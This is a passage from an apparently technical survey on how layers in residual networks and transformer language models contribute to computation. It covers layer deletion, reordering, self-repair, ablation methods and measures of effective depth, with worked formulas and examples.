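Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 1.5% of those through 17, and less than 0.04% of those through 27. Overall, only one path in 1,024 remains, yet the network still classifies about 80% of the images correctly, which would be hard to explain if all paths mattered equally.

Veit and colleagues argue that the network relies mainly on its short paths. They measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, reaches the input along paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, to favor paths of about those lengths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

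This is good evidence that training doesn't need the long paths, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary trained network does with them. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, whereas deleting a layer removes its whole write. The second network shows only that a different training run can succeed without long paths.

### Refinement within a group of blocks

Greff and colleagues explain the same results by iterative refinement. When a block is missing, the next one receives a rougher version of the features it usually receives.

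They tested whether ResNet-50 meets their condition, that the estimates are right on average after every block, using 5,000 validation images. In the first three of the network's four groups of blocks, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last group, which has three blocks, the early estimates were too low on average.

The test is less demanding than it looks. Nobody can observe the value that a feature is "heading for". If the state at the end of a group of $L$ blocks stands in for it, the error after block $k$ is

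$$a^k - a^L = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{L} F_j,$$

where $F_j$ is the write of block $j$. The sum has fewer terms at each block, so the spread will tend to shrink even if the writes are unrelated to one another. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, which standardizes values across many images, and Greff and colleagues note that this may keep the average write near zero. A group that computed a new feature in every block could therefore pass the test too.

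Greff and colleagues still propose a hierarchy between groups of blocks, with a learned projection changing the size of the state from one group to the next. On this view, ResNet-50 would have a few levels of features, each built up over several blocks. The shuffling experiment by Veit and colleagues can't test this, because they swapped only blocks with matching sizes, which rules out swaps between groups. Deleting a block where the size changes did extra damage, which fits the idea, although the projection itself stayed in place.

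Training may also favor refinement for a more general reason, which Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, or error, if the final classifier reads the state $h$ directly. A small write changes it by about the dot product of the write and the gradient, the quantity that Belrose and colleagues later measured in Pythia 6.9B. Suppose the loss is 2.0, the gradient is (3, −4) and the block writes (−0.1, 0.05). The dot product is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, so the loss falls to about 1.5. Applying the approximation to one block after another gives

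$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}.$$

Training lowers the left side, and it can do this by making each block's write point against the gradient, so that every block improves the answer a little.

But the argument implies only that training acts on the sum of the terms, not on each term separately. A block could write an intermediate result in a direction that the classifier ignores, which adds zero to the sum, and a later block could use that result to reduce the loss a great deal, so training would favor the pair. Layers can therefore tend to write along the negative gradient even if some of them carry out steps of a computation.

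Jastrzębski and colleagues found both kinds of behavior in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine between a block's write and the gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly negative for later ones. Most of the later blocks made small changes, and many of the images they corrected had been close to the boundary between right and wrong. In the two networks without learned projections, the first writes were up to twice as large as the state they changed, and deleting the first block was catastrophic. No deletion did as much damage in the two networks with projections. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the projections, or the first blocks where there are none, build new representations, and that the later blocks mostly refine them.

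If refinement meant repeating one operation, the blocks of a group could share weights. The evidence is mixed. Greff and colleagues cite work in which sharing weights within a group reduced accuracy only slightly, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that, without a remedy, the states in networks with shared blocks grew out of control and the networks overfitted.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

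Every layer in a transformer takes in and puts out vectors of the same size, so researchers can delete or move any layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of varied text. They either deleted the layer or swapped it with the next one. For layer 3, deletion gives the order 1, 2, 4, 5, and swapping gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Without further training, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is right.

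That range applies only to the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. And 72% is robust only compared with VGG, since losing a single layer can still reduce accuracy by more than a quarter.

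In the middle of the models, swapping two neighbors did less harm than deleting one. If $A$ and $B$ are the functions that compute the two layers' writes, the normal order and the swapped order give

$$h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)) \quad \text{and} \quad h + B(h) + A(h + B(h)).$$

Swapping two adjacent layers leaves their combined output unchanged if neither layer's write changes what the other one writes. Deleting layer $A$ removes its whole write, $A(h)$, whereas swapping it with its neighbor changes only how the two layers respond to each other. Lad and colleagues infer that some operations can run in either order, and say that this needs more experiments. Their swap results are evidence against a chain in which every middle layer depends on the result of the layer just before it, but a layer could still depend on one several layers earlier, because swapping neighbors keeps those two layers in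 order.

### Four proposed stages

The differences between early, middle and late layers led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models work in four stages. In the first proposed stage, detokenization, the early layers join tokens that are only parts of words into whole words and names. Consistent with this, attention in the early layers concentrates on nearby tokens. They also compared sequences that end in a word split into four tokens with sequences that don't, and found heads in early layers that responded specifically to split words. In one head of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of the split word attended most strongly to the word's first token.

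Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from the weights of GPT-2, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$. Before the conversion to attention weights, the score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is therefore a sum of six terms:

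$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

$W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ is the number by which normalization divides each vector. Apart from this division, the first term depends only on the two tokens. For the token "iens", head 7 gave its highest score to " sap", as in "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top token was " Peter". Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores separate tokens that belong together from other tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, but four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. The terms that contain only positions give higher scores to nearby tokens.

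This is strong evidence that the first layer of GPT-2 joins the parts of words, since it doesn't depend on a choice of example texts. But it doesn't show that later layers need the joined word, or explain why deleting the first layer is so harmful. Lad and colleagues explain that harm differently, regarding the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts tokens into the format of the rest of the stream.

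Lad and colleagues call the second stage feature engineering, and propose that the model works out more abstract properties of the text there. They trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but only at around 60% on a question with two possible answers. The logit lens gave no confident prediction at that depth, so they infer that the features are present before the model uses them to choose a word.

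The third stage, prediction ensembling, would turn these features into candidate words. From about the middle of the models, the logit lens's predictions became more certain and closer to the final output. "Prediction neurons" also began to appear there. These are MLP neurons whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and their number peaked at about 85% of the depth. To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself.

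In the proposed final stage, residual sharpening, the last layers remove unlikely candidates. In these layers, neurons that strongly lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons, and the MLP sublayers produce their largest outputs. Lad and colleagues also tried running a group of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of the network made the output more certain, and repeating those at 80 to 90% of the depth improved scores on some benchmarks.

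The evidence that regions of the network differ is stronger than the evidence that they carry out the steps of a procedure. Deleting and swapping layers distinguishes the two ends of the network from the middle, but the boundary between the second and third stages is based on probes, lenses and counts of neurons. None of the experiments changes a feature from the second stage to see whether the third stage produces a different word. The "-ing" result also has another explanation, since a probe with more inputs can combine evidence that the model never combines.

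Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that single tokens may not follow the average pattern. They called the four stages a framework in the preprint's abstract, but a hypothesis in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

### Shuffled, reversed and parallel layers

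Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. If the painters all understand the same kind of picture, some can leave or change places without ruining it. To test this, the researchers left the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B alone and rearranged a growing number in between, without retraining. They tested the altered models on five benchmarks, from word prediction to math problems.

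| What they did with the middle layers | Damage, from least to most |
|---|---|
| Ran them side by side, averaged the outputs, and repeated this three times | 1 |
| Ran them in random order | 2 |
| Ran them in reverse order | 3 |
| Ran them side by side once and averaged the outputs | 4 |
| Skipped them | 5 |
| Replaced them all with copies of the center layer | 6, by far the worst |

Running the layers in the wrong order worked better than removing them, so they still contributed something useful when their input came from different layers than in training. Replacing them with copies of the center layer was much worse than removing them, so the middle layers don't all perform the same operation. This counts more against a version of iterative refinement with interchangeable layers than against the other three readings of depth. Greff and colleagues make a weaker claim, which allows that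 a network could learn a particular order of refinements.

Skipping layers did similar damage in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive, especially to reordering.

The loops might seem to show that the middle layers use one another's results. When all of them run side by side, none can read what another has just written, and a second pass makes that possible. Sun and colleagues had predicted an improvement for this reason, since a painter of wheels may need to see the body of a car first. They also found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. But averaging offers a simpler explanation. If $M$ layers each return the state plus their own write $g_j$, the average is

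$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(h + g_j(h)\big) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(h).$$

Averaging the writes of ten layers shrinks each to a tenth of its usual size, so it takes about ten passes to add the usual total. The best number of passes would then grow with the number of layers even if no layer used another's result. Adding the writes instead of averaging them would help to separate the effect of averaging from that of layers using each other's results.

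Comparing tasks gives better evidence that the order of layers matters. Most kinds of rearrangement lowered performance most on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Performance held up better on tasks that depend on common sense about everyday situations. In one GSM8K problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, the model with parallel layers set up the right sums but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning within a single pass depends on the order of the layers.

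Part of the difference may come from the length of the answers. A GSM8K answer takes many tokens, and one wrong digit can make it wrong. If a change gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer that needs 100 correct tokens is right only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, while an answer that needs a single choice is right 99% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because ARC questions also need only a single choice. Still, a harder task can be easier to disrupt without involving more steps.

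### When later layers compensate

Deleting a layer may do little harm because the layer contributes little, or because other layers change their output to make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in language models recalling facts, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

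Ablation can make a layer look much less important than it was in the normal run. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a late MLP layer then subtracts 1. If we remove the attention layer, a second attention layer adds 1 more than usual and the MLP layer subtracts nothing. The score falls by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is a third of what the first layer added in the normal run.

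McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the phenomenon self-repair. Lad and colleagues cite it as evidence for iterative refinement, since layers that all improve the same estimate would have more to correct when one is missing. But a staged procedure could also compensate, if a second route supplied an intermediate result when the first one failed.

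Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers partly undo each other's writes in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between the two writes was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, they multiplied the first layer's write by a factor from 0 to 2 before the second layer received it. Doubling the write made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Deleting it (a factor of 0) made the similarity positive, and the second layer wrote part of what was missing. This compensation was strongest in early layers.

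They then approximated the second layer by a linear function and looked for directions in which its response is a multiple $\lambda$ of the change it receives. If a deletion removes a component $v$ along such a direction, the second layer's write changes by $-\lambda v$, and the change after both layers is

$$-v - \lambda v = -(1+\lambda)v.$$

In the directions where the first layer wrote most, $\lambda$ had one cluster near −1 and another near 0.5. At −1, the deletion has no effect in that direction after the second layer, even though the second layer had received the component and responded to it. At 0.5, the missing amount grows by half. Deleting a layer can therefore understate the role of one part of what the layer writes and overstate the role of another.

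The approximation holds for small changes, and deleting a write is a large one. Patrawala and colleagues warn that the extreme settings put the model in states that never occur normally, and that the boost may be a separate kind of self-repair. They found no such correction between neighboring layers in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 was one of the model families that tolerated deletions in Lad and colleagues' experiments, so these corrections can't be the general reason that language models still work after losing a layer.

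### When the remaining layers receive unfamiliar states

Severe damage is also hard to interpret, because every layer after a deletion receives a state unlike those it received during training and may fail for that reason alone. When Veit and colleagues removed any one layer from the VGG network, its performance dropped to chance. This result shows that the layers depend on their usual input, but not what any of them computes.

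Replacing the middle layers of Llama 2 with copies of the center layer also harmed the model partly in this way. Sun and colleagues compared the states in that model with those in a model that skipped the same layers. With the layers skipped, the states after different layers resembled one another about as much as in the full model. With the center layer repeated, the states became less similar, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Both models lacked the same middle layers, so the missing computations can't explain why the model with the copies did so much worse.

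Retraining can help separate the two causes. If a little training restores performance, the deleted layer wasn't the only possible source of what was missing. Sun and colleagues trained shortened versions of Llama 2 7B for one pass through the ARC training questions. This helped when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers and hurt when they had skipped more. But the improvement is ambiguous, because training can either adapt the remaining layers to unfamiliar states or teach them to do the skipped layers' work. The same ambiguity affects their main results for BERT, because they fine-tuned it on each task as part of the standard evaluation.

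### Zero and mean ablation

The experiments by Veit, Lad and Sun all delete a layer by zero ablation. Mean ablation instead replaces what the layer writes with its average over many inputs, so it removes only the part that varies from input to input.

Suppose a layer writes 10 in some direction for half of all inputs and 12 for the other half, and a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 8)$ from that number, which gives 2 or 4. Mean ablation replaces the number with 11, so the result is always 3. The later layer can no longer distinguish the two halves, but its output stays within the normal range. Zero ablation replaces the number with 0, so the later layer returns 0, which it never does normally. Zero ablation does more damage because it also removes a constant offset that carries no information about the input.

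For a write $g$ with average $\mu$, the expected squared size of the change from replacing it with a constant $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g - c\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - c\rVert^2.$$

The mean μ of a layer's writes is the constant replacement that disturbs the state least, and zero ablation adds $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to the mean squared disturbance. If the average write is zero, as Greff and colleagues propose for residual image networks, mean ablation and zero ablation are identical. They differ in language models, where Belrose and colleagues found that the average write of later layers is not zero. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to keep their deletions comparable with their swaps, so some of the damage they report may come from losing this constant offset rather than information about the text.

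Replacing a layer's output with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) can also produce states that never occur in normal operation. If a layer writes −1 for half of all inputs and +1 for the rest, its average output is 0, a value it never writes. A later layer that computes the absolute value would then get 0 instead of 1. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. Averaging over arithmetic questions preserves the information that the text is arithmetic, while averaging over all kinds of text removes it, which can make the same layer seem to matter more.

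Both methods replace the write with the same value on every input, so neither can test whether a different intermediate result would lead to the answer a proposed procedure predicts.

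## Measuring whether later layers build on earlier ones

A staged reading requires later layers to use the results of earlier ones. Researchers can test this by skipping one layer and measuring how much that changes what later layers add to the residual stream. Measuring the damage from deleting a layer isn't enough, because two layers may both matter but work independently. A small change in the later layers is evidence against a staged reading, but a large one doesn't establish it, since a layer that corrects an earlier estimate also depends on what earlier layers wrote.

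### The relative change in a later write

Csordás and colleagues run a prompt through a model and record the state $h_l$ that enters each layer. They then run the same prompt again but skip layer $s$, so that the state passes it unchanged, and record the new states $\bar{h}_l$. The score for a later layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert_2},$$

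which is the size of the change in layer $l$'s write divided by the size of the original write. A score of 0 means that layer $l$ writes exactly the same thing without layer $s$.

In the toy network that gives the last digit of $a + b$, when $a = 6$ and $b = 7$, layer 1 writes the sum, 13, and layer 2 writes the digit 3. Without layer 1, the sum slot holds 0, so layer 2 writes 0 and the score is |3 − 0|/3 = 1. If layer 2 instead computes the digit directly from $a$ and $b$, it writes 3 with or without layer 1, and the score is 0.

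In a real transformer, the score can be high even if layer $l$ uses no result from layer $s$, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size. Suppose the state is (3, 0) and layer $s$ adds (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length 1. Without layer $s$, the rescaled state is (1, 0). A later layer that reads only the first number therefore gets 1 instead of 0.6, even though layer $s$ added nothing to that number. If layer $s$ had added only (0, 0.3), the first number would have been 0.995 after rescaling, and skipping layer $s$ would have barely changed it. Layers that add little relative to the size of the state therefore tend to get low scores.

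### Weak dependence in the second half of a model

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often greatly changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as the first-half layers for the model's output probabilities. The researchers infer that the second-half layers make important adjustments to the prediction, mostly independently of one another.

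Other measurements changed at about the same depth. The size of each write relative to the state dropped near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Many writes in the first half of the network pointed partly against the existing state, while writes in the second half reinforced it. These results agree with the skipping experiment but aren't fully independent of it, because with rescaling, removing a small write is less disruptive.

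A second version of the experiment tests whether the model reuses a result at a later position in the text. The researchers chose a position, skipped a layer only up to that point, and measured the writes only after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The effect on later predictions also dropped, but part of that drop follows from the architecture. For example, no layer reads what the last layer writes, so skipping the last layer at earlier positions can't change a later prediction. The experiment also kept the text fixed, so it doesn't measure how late layers affect everything that follows through the tokens they help choose when a model writes out its reasoning.

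To find direct links, the researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that layer. A few pairs of layers had stronger links than the rest, and the layers in these pairs were not always close together. Some pairs may belong to known mechanisms such as induction heads, in which two attention heads in different layers together continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Later layers can therefore depend only weakly on earlier ones overall, even if particular pairs perform two-step computations.

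### Ten problems and a maximum

For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues report the highest score across all positions and problems. They chose the maximum because a layer might combine earlier results only rarely. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applies the same protocol to models that gain layers during training. It notes that in the future-token version, the maximum also covers several splitting points.

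A low maximum is fairly strong evidence against a dependence, because no position in the sample showed a large change. But the sample is small. If a dependence occurs in one problem out of 20, a random sample of ten problems will not include it about 60% of the time.

We can conclude less from a high maximum. Suppose one position in 100 has a score of 1 and the others have 0.1. The average is about 0.11, but among 300 positions the maximum will be 1 about 95% of the time. A strong effect in the first half of the model could therefore be typical or come from a few unusual tokens.

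Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used averages instead, studying Qwen3-8B-Base as it answered ten GSM8K questions. Skipping middle layers changed later layers' writes the most. This was also true when they skipped a layer only while the model read the question, so information from the middle layers at the question's positions affects how the model computes its answer. For the skipping experiments, however, they averaged each layer's write over all positions before comparing the runs with and without the skip. A change of +1 at one position and −1 at another would cancel out, so their scores can miss dependence that the maximum would detect.

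### Other models and other kinds of input

In the experiments by Csordás and colleagues, the 8B and 405B Llama 3.1 models behaved like the 70B model. The contrast between the halves was weaker in Qwen 3, and the 32B version differed more from the Llama models. Its early layers made little use of what other layers had computed at earlier positions. Around layer 40, it began to combine information across positions, and a single layer gathered much of what earlier layers had written. A model can therefore accumulate results in parallel for half its depth and combine them later, which resembles the parallel routes in Darade and Thorat's arithmetic networks more than a chain of steps.

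Late layers also depend weakly on one another in protein models, which treat amino acids as tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 26 such models from seven families. Many of them fill in masked tokens and have no "future" positions, so the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other, masked ones. With 40 proteins as input, skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation. The contrast with earlier layers grew with model size in most families, but not in ProGen3.

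The five families that don't predict from left to right also had a region of weak effects in their early layers. In one of these, ESM3, effects were weaker in the early region than in the late one. ESM3 can take in a protein's sequence, its structure or both, and the states for sequence alone and structure alone were very similar through the first 60% of its layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form and leave most of the main computation to later layers. An active first half and a passive second half are therefore common in deep networks, but not universal.

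Attention is the only route between positions, so removing it separately from the MLPs can help explain why late layers affect later tokens so little. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) removed the attention writes in Pythia-410M from a chosen layer to the end, at every position except the last. Predictions at two of those positions generally changed less when the removal started at a later layer. This is weak evidence that late attention matters less, because starting later also removes attention from fewer layers.

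Their comparison of the two sublayers avoids that problem. They removed either all attention writes or all MLP writes from the same starting layer onward. Removing the MLP writes pushed the model's original first choice much further down the ranking than removing the attention writes did, by several orders of magnitude when they started early. This fits the view that late layers mostly adjust the prediction at each position separately, but the result comes from one small model and two prompts. Removing MLP writes may also do extra damage by deleting a constant offset, as zero ablation does for whole layers.

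### Harder questions and the depth score

To test their prediction that longer chains of steps occupy more layers, Csordás and colleagues let $e_l$ be the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on the writes of all later layers at later positions, and defined the depth score

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}.$$

One score for whether later layers build on earlier ones is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of problems with labeled difficulty levels, or with the number of facts on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts in sequence. Both tests used 20 examples at each level.

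The score could easily miss one extra step, though. Suppose the effects add up to 20 and their average depth is layer 25. If a harder question requires an additional step with an effect of 0.5 at layer 60, the score rises only to

$$\frac{20 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 60}{20.5} \approx 25.9.$$

With 20 examples per level, variation between questions could hide a difference of that size. A MATH problem's difficulty is also only a rough guide to how many steps a single pass requires, because a written solution spreads its steps over many tokens.

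In a separate test, the researchers replaced the state at one token's position after a given layer with an average state, to see how deep into the model that position still supplies needed information. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterward. If the model had worked through the numbers in order, the later ones should have stayed important for longer. But the test shows only when information has left a position. The model could copy all the numbers to the answer's position by the middle layers and then combine them there one at a time, although the weak dependence among second-half layers makes this less likely. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, and patching can test such questions more directly.

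The researchers also found networks that do use more depth for later steps. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, along with MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers at different depths. In the four examples they inspected, later steps of a calculation involved later layers, and models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers than models trained to predict the questions too. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems changed little. The standard architecture therefore allows this kind of processing, but the training of general language models may discourage it.

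*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a seemingly contrary result. It describes searches for altered sequences of a model's layers, with some repeated or skipped, that produce the right answer to a question. Harder questions were more likely to require repeated layers in five of six models, but they were also more likely to require skipped layers in four models. Part of the trend may arise because the normal sequence fails more often on harder questions, so the right answer has to come from an altered one.

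### Scores for effective depth

"Effective depth" commonly refers to the number of layers a model uses for substantial computation, as opposed to small adjustments. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) measured it in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One definition uses the layer where writes begin to reinforce the state instead of opposing it, and another uses the layer where the divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final output drops below half its maximum.

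Effective depth was a roughly constant fraction of total depth across model sizes under the first definition, and a slightly larger fraction in larger models under the second. Neither measure was consistently higher on contest mathematics than on easier tasks, or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models reason better because they write more, not because they process each token more deeply.

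The values depend heavily on the definition. For the 32B instruction-tuned model on GSM8K, the first definition gives layer 46 of 64 and the second gives layer 58. The values can also vary by task. For one 1.5B model, the second definition gives layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Both definitions also describe only the states and writes themselves, so they don't show whether one layer uses another's result.

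Measures based on the similarity of states can be even more misleading. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, examine the score

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $c_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the states after layers $i$ and $j$. The sum covers every pair of layers in both orders, and each layer paired with itself, so the score is 1 divided by the average similarity. If all the states were identical the score would be 1, and if they had nothing in common it would be $L$. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30, which might suggest that they waste nearly all their depth.

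A low score doesn't show that layers are unused, and Gahtan and colleagues caution against reading it that way. Each state contains all earlier writes, so neighboring states are similar even if every write is completely new. In a network with $L$ layers, equally large and unrelated writes give a score of $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models scored lower still, largely because their writes were correlated.

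Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of the 14B version, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

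The comparison covered only one pair of models, and the method can miss a small part of the state. If a new intermediate result makes up 1% of the state's squared length, a map that misses it but predicts everything else exactly has a relative error of only √0.01 = 0.1. Two models that carried out the same steps at different speeds would also match at equal relative depths, so the pattern doesn't show that the layers merely refine a prediction.

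### What several layers write only together

Skipping layers one at a time doesn't show what they do as a group, because their separate effects don't simply add up. *Accordion* (2026) uses a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removes the second passes of three neighboring layers, both all at once and one at a time. In all eight groups, removing the three together did less damage than the sum of the separate removals.

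Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the part of a computation that appears only when every layer in a group is present. For a group $T$ and any selection $S$ from it, let $F^S(h)$ be the state that results when only the layers in $S$ act on $h$, in their normal order. The joint component is

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h).$$

For two layers this is $F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + h$. Suppose $h = 1$, layer 1 writes $g_1(h) = h$ and layer 2 writes $g_2(h) = h^2$. Either layer alone turns 1 into 2. Together, layer 1 turns 1 into 2 and layer 2 then adds 4, which gives 6. The joint component is

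$$U = 6 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 3.$$

This is the difference between the 4 that layer 2 writes after layer 1 and the 1 it would write without layer 1. With three layers, the formula also subtracts whatever any pair produces, leaving only the part that requires all three.

Kim and Lim divide the size of $U_T$ by the size of the last layer's write when all the other layers are present, which gives a score of 3/4 here. The score can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the write. For example, if a layer normally writes 2 but would write 5 without the layer before it, the score is |2 − 5|/2 = 1.5.

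They tracked this score through the training of seven models, using Wikipedia text and groups of two to six neighboring layers. They started from random weights for Pythia and from the earliest public checkpoint for OLMo and Amber.

| Model | Two layers, start to end | Six layers, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.02 to 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.07 to 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

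The score grew in every model and for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B the growth began only after about 2 billion tokens of training. This is good evidence that the interaction between layers is learned, and not just a consequence of stacking them.

The large values for six layers require more caution. Here $U_T$ combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, one from normal operation and 31 from runs with one to five layers missing. If these versions varied independently around a common value, their alternating sum would be about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large as the typical variation. Variation of a quarter of the write's size would then be enough for a score of 1.40. Some of the growth may therefore mean that trained layers react more strongly to unfamiliar states.

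To test whether the joint component affects the output, the researchers subtracted it from the state just after the last layer of the group, and compared this with subtracting a random vector of the same length. Removing the joint component raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than subtracting the random vector did in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The difference was sometimes small, as for four layers of Amber, where the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

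This makes it unlikely that the joint component is just a mathematical leftover. However, a random vector is a weak control. Most directions in a state with thousands of dimensions have little effect on the output, while the joint component lies in directions that the layer writes to. Subtracting the joint component of a different token would be a stricter control.

Pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have smaller joint components, but similar states did not reliably mean that the layers were redundant. In Amber, removing the two neighboring layers with the most similar states raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9.

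### Whether the two studies conflict

Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half of a network hardly build on one another, while Kim and Lim conclude that deep models do more than accumulate independent refinements. Yet both studies score two neighboring layers in the same way. They take the change in the second layer's write when the first layer is missing and divide it by that write. The studies differ in what they apply the score to and how they summarize it.

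| | Csordás and colleagues | Kim and Lim |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers | Seven models with 16 to 32 layers |
| Text | Ten math problems | Wikipedia articles |
| Layers compared | Any layer with any later one | Two to six neighboring layers |
| Summary | Largest change at any position | Average over positions and groups |

An average over the whole depth of a model can be high even if the second half contributes little to it. In six of the seven models that Kim and Lim studied, the group of four layers with the largest joint component began at layer 5 or earlier, which agrees with the strong dependence in the first half of Llama. In the seventh, Amber, that group was layers 27 to 30 of 32. For pairs, the largest joint component was near the top of the network in five of the seven models, so neighboring late layers can depend on each other strongly. Both results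 are consistent with weak dependence between most second-half layers of a much larger model.

The two conclusions are also less opposed than they sound, because refinement can involve strong dependence between layers. Suppose the target value is 8, the state starts at 0, and each layer moves it half of the remaining distance. Layer 1 writes 4 and layer 2 writes 2. Without layer 1, layer 2 would write 4, so the joint component is 2 − 4 = −2 and the normalized score is 1. That is higher than the 3/4 in the earlier example, although both layers only improve the same estimate. For larger groups of such layers, the score is also exactly 1. If each layer covers only a twentieth of the remaining distance, the score for a pair falls to 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05.

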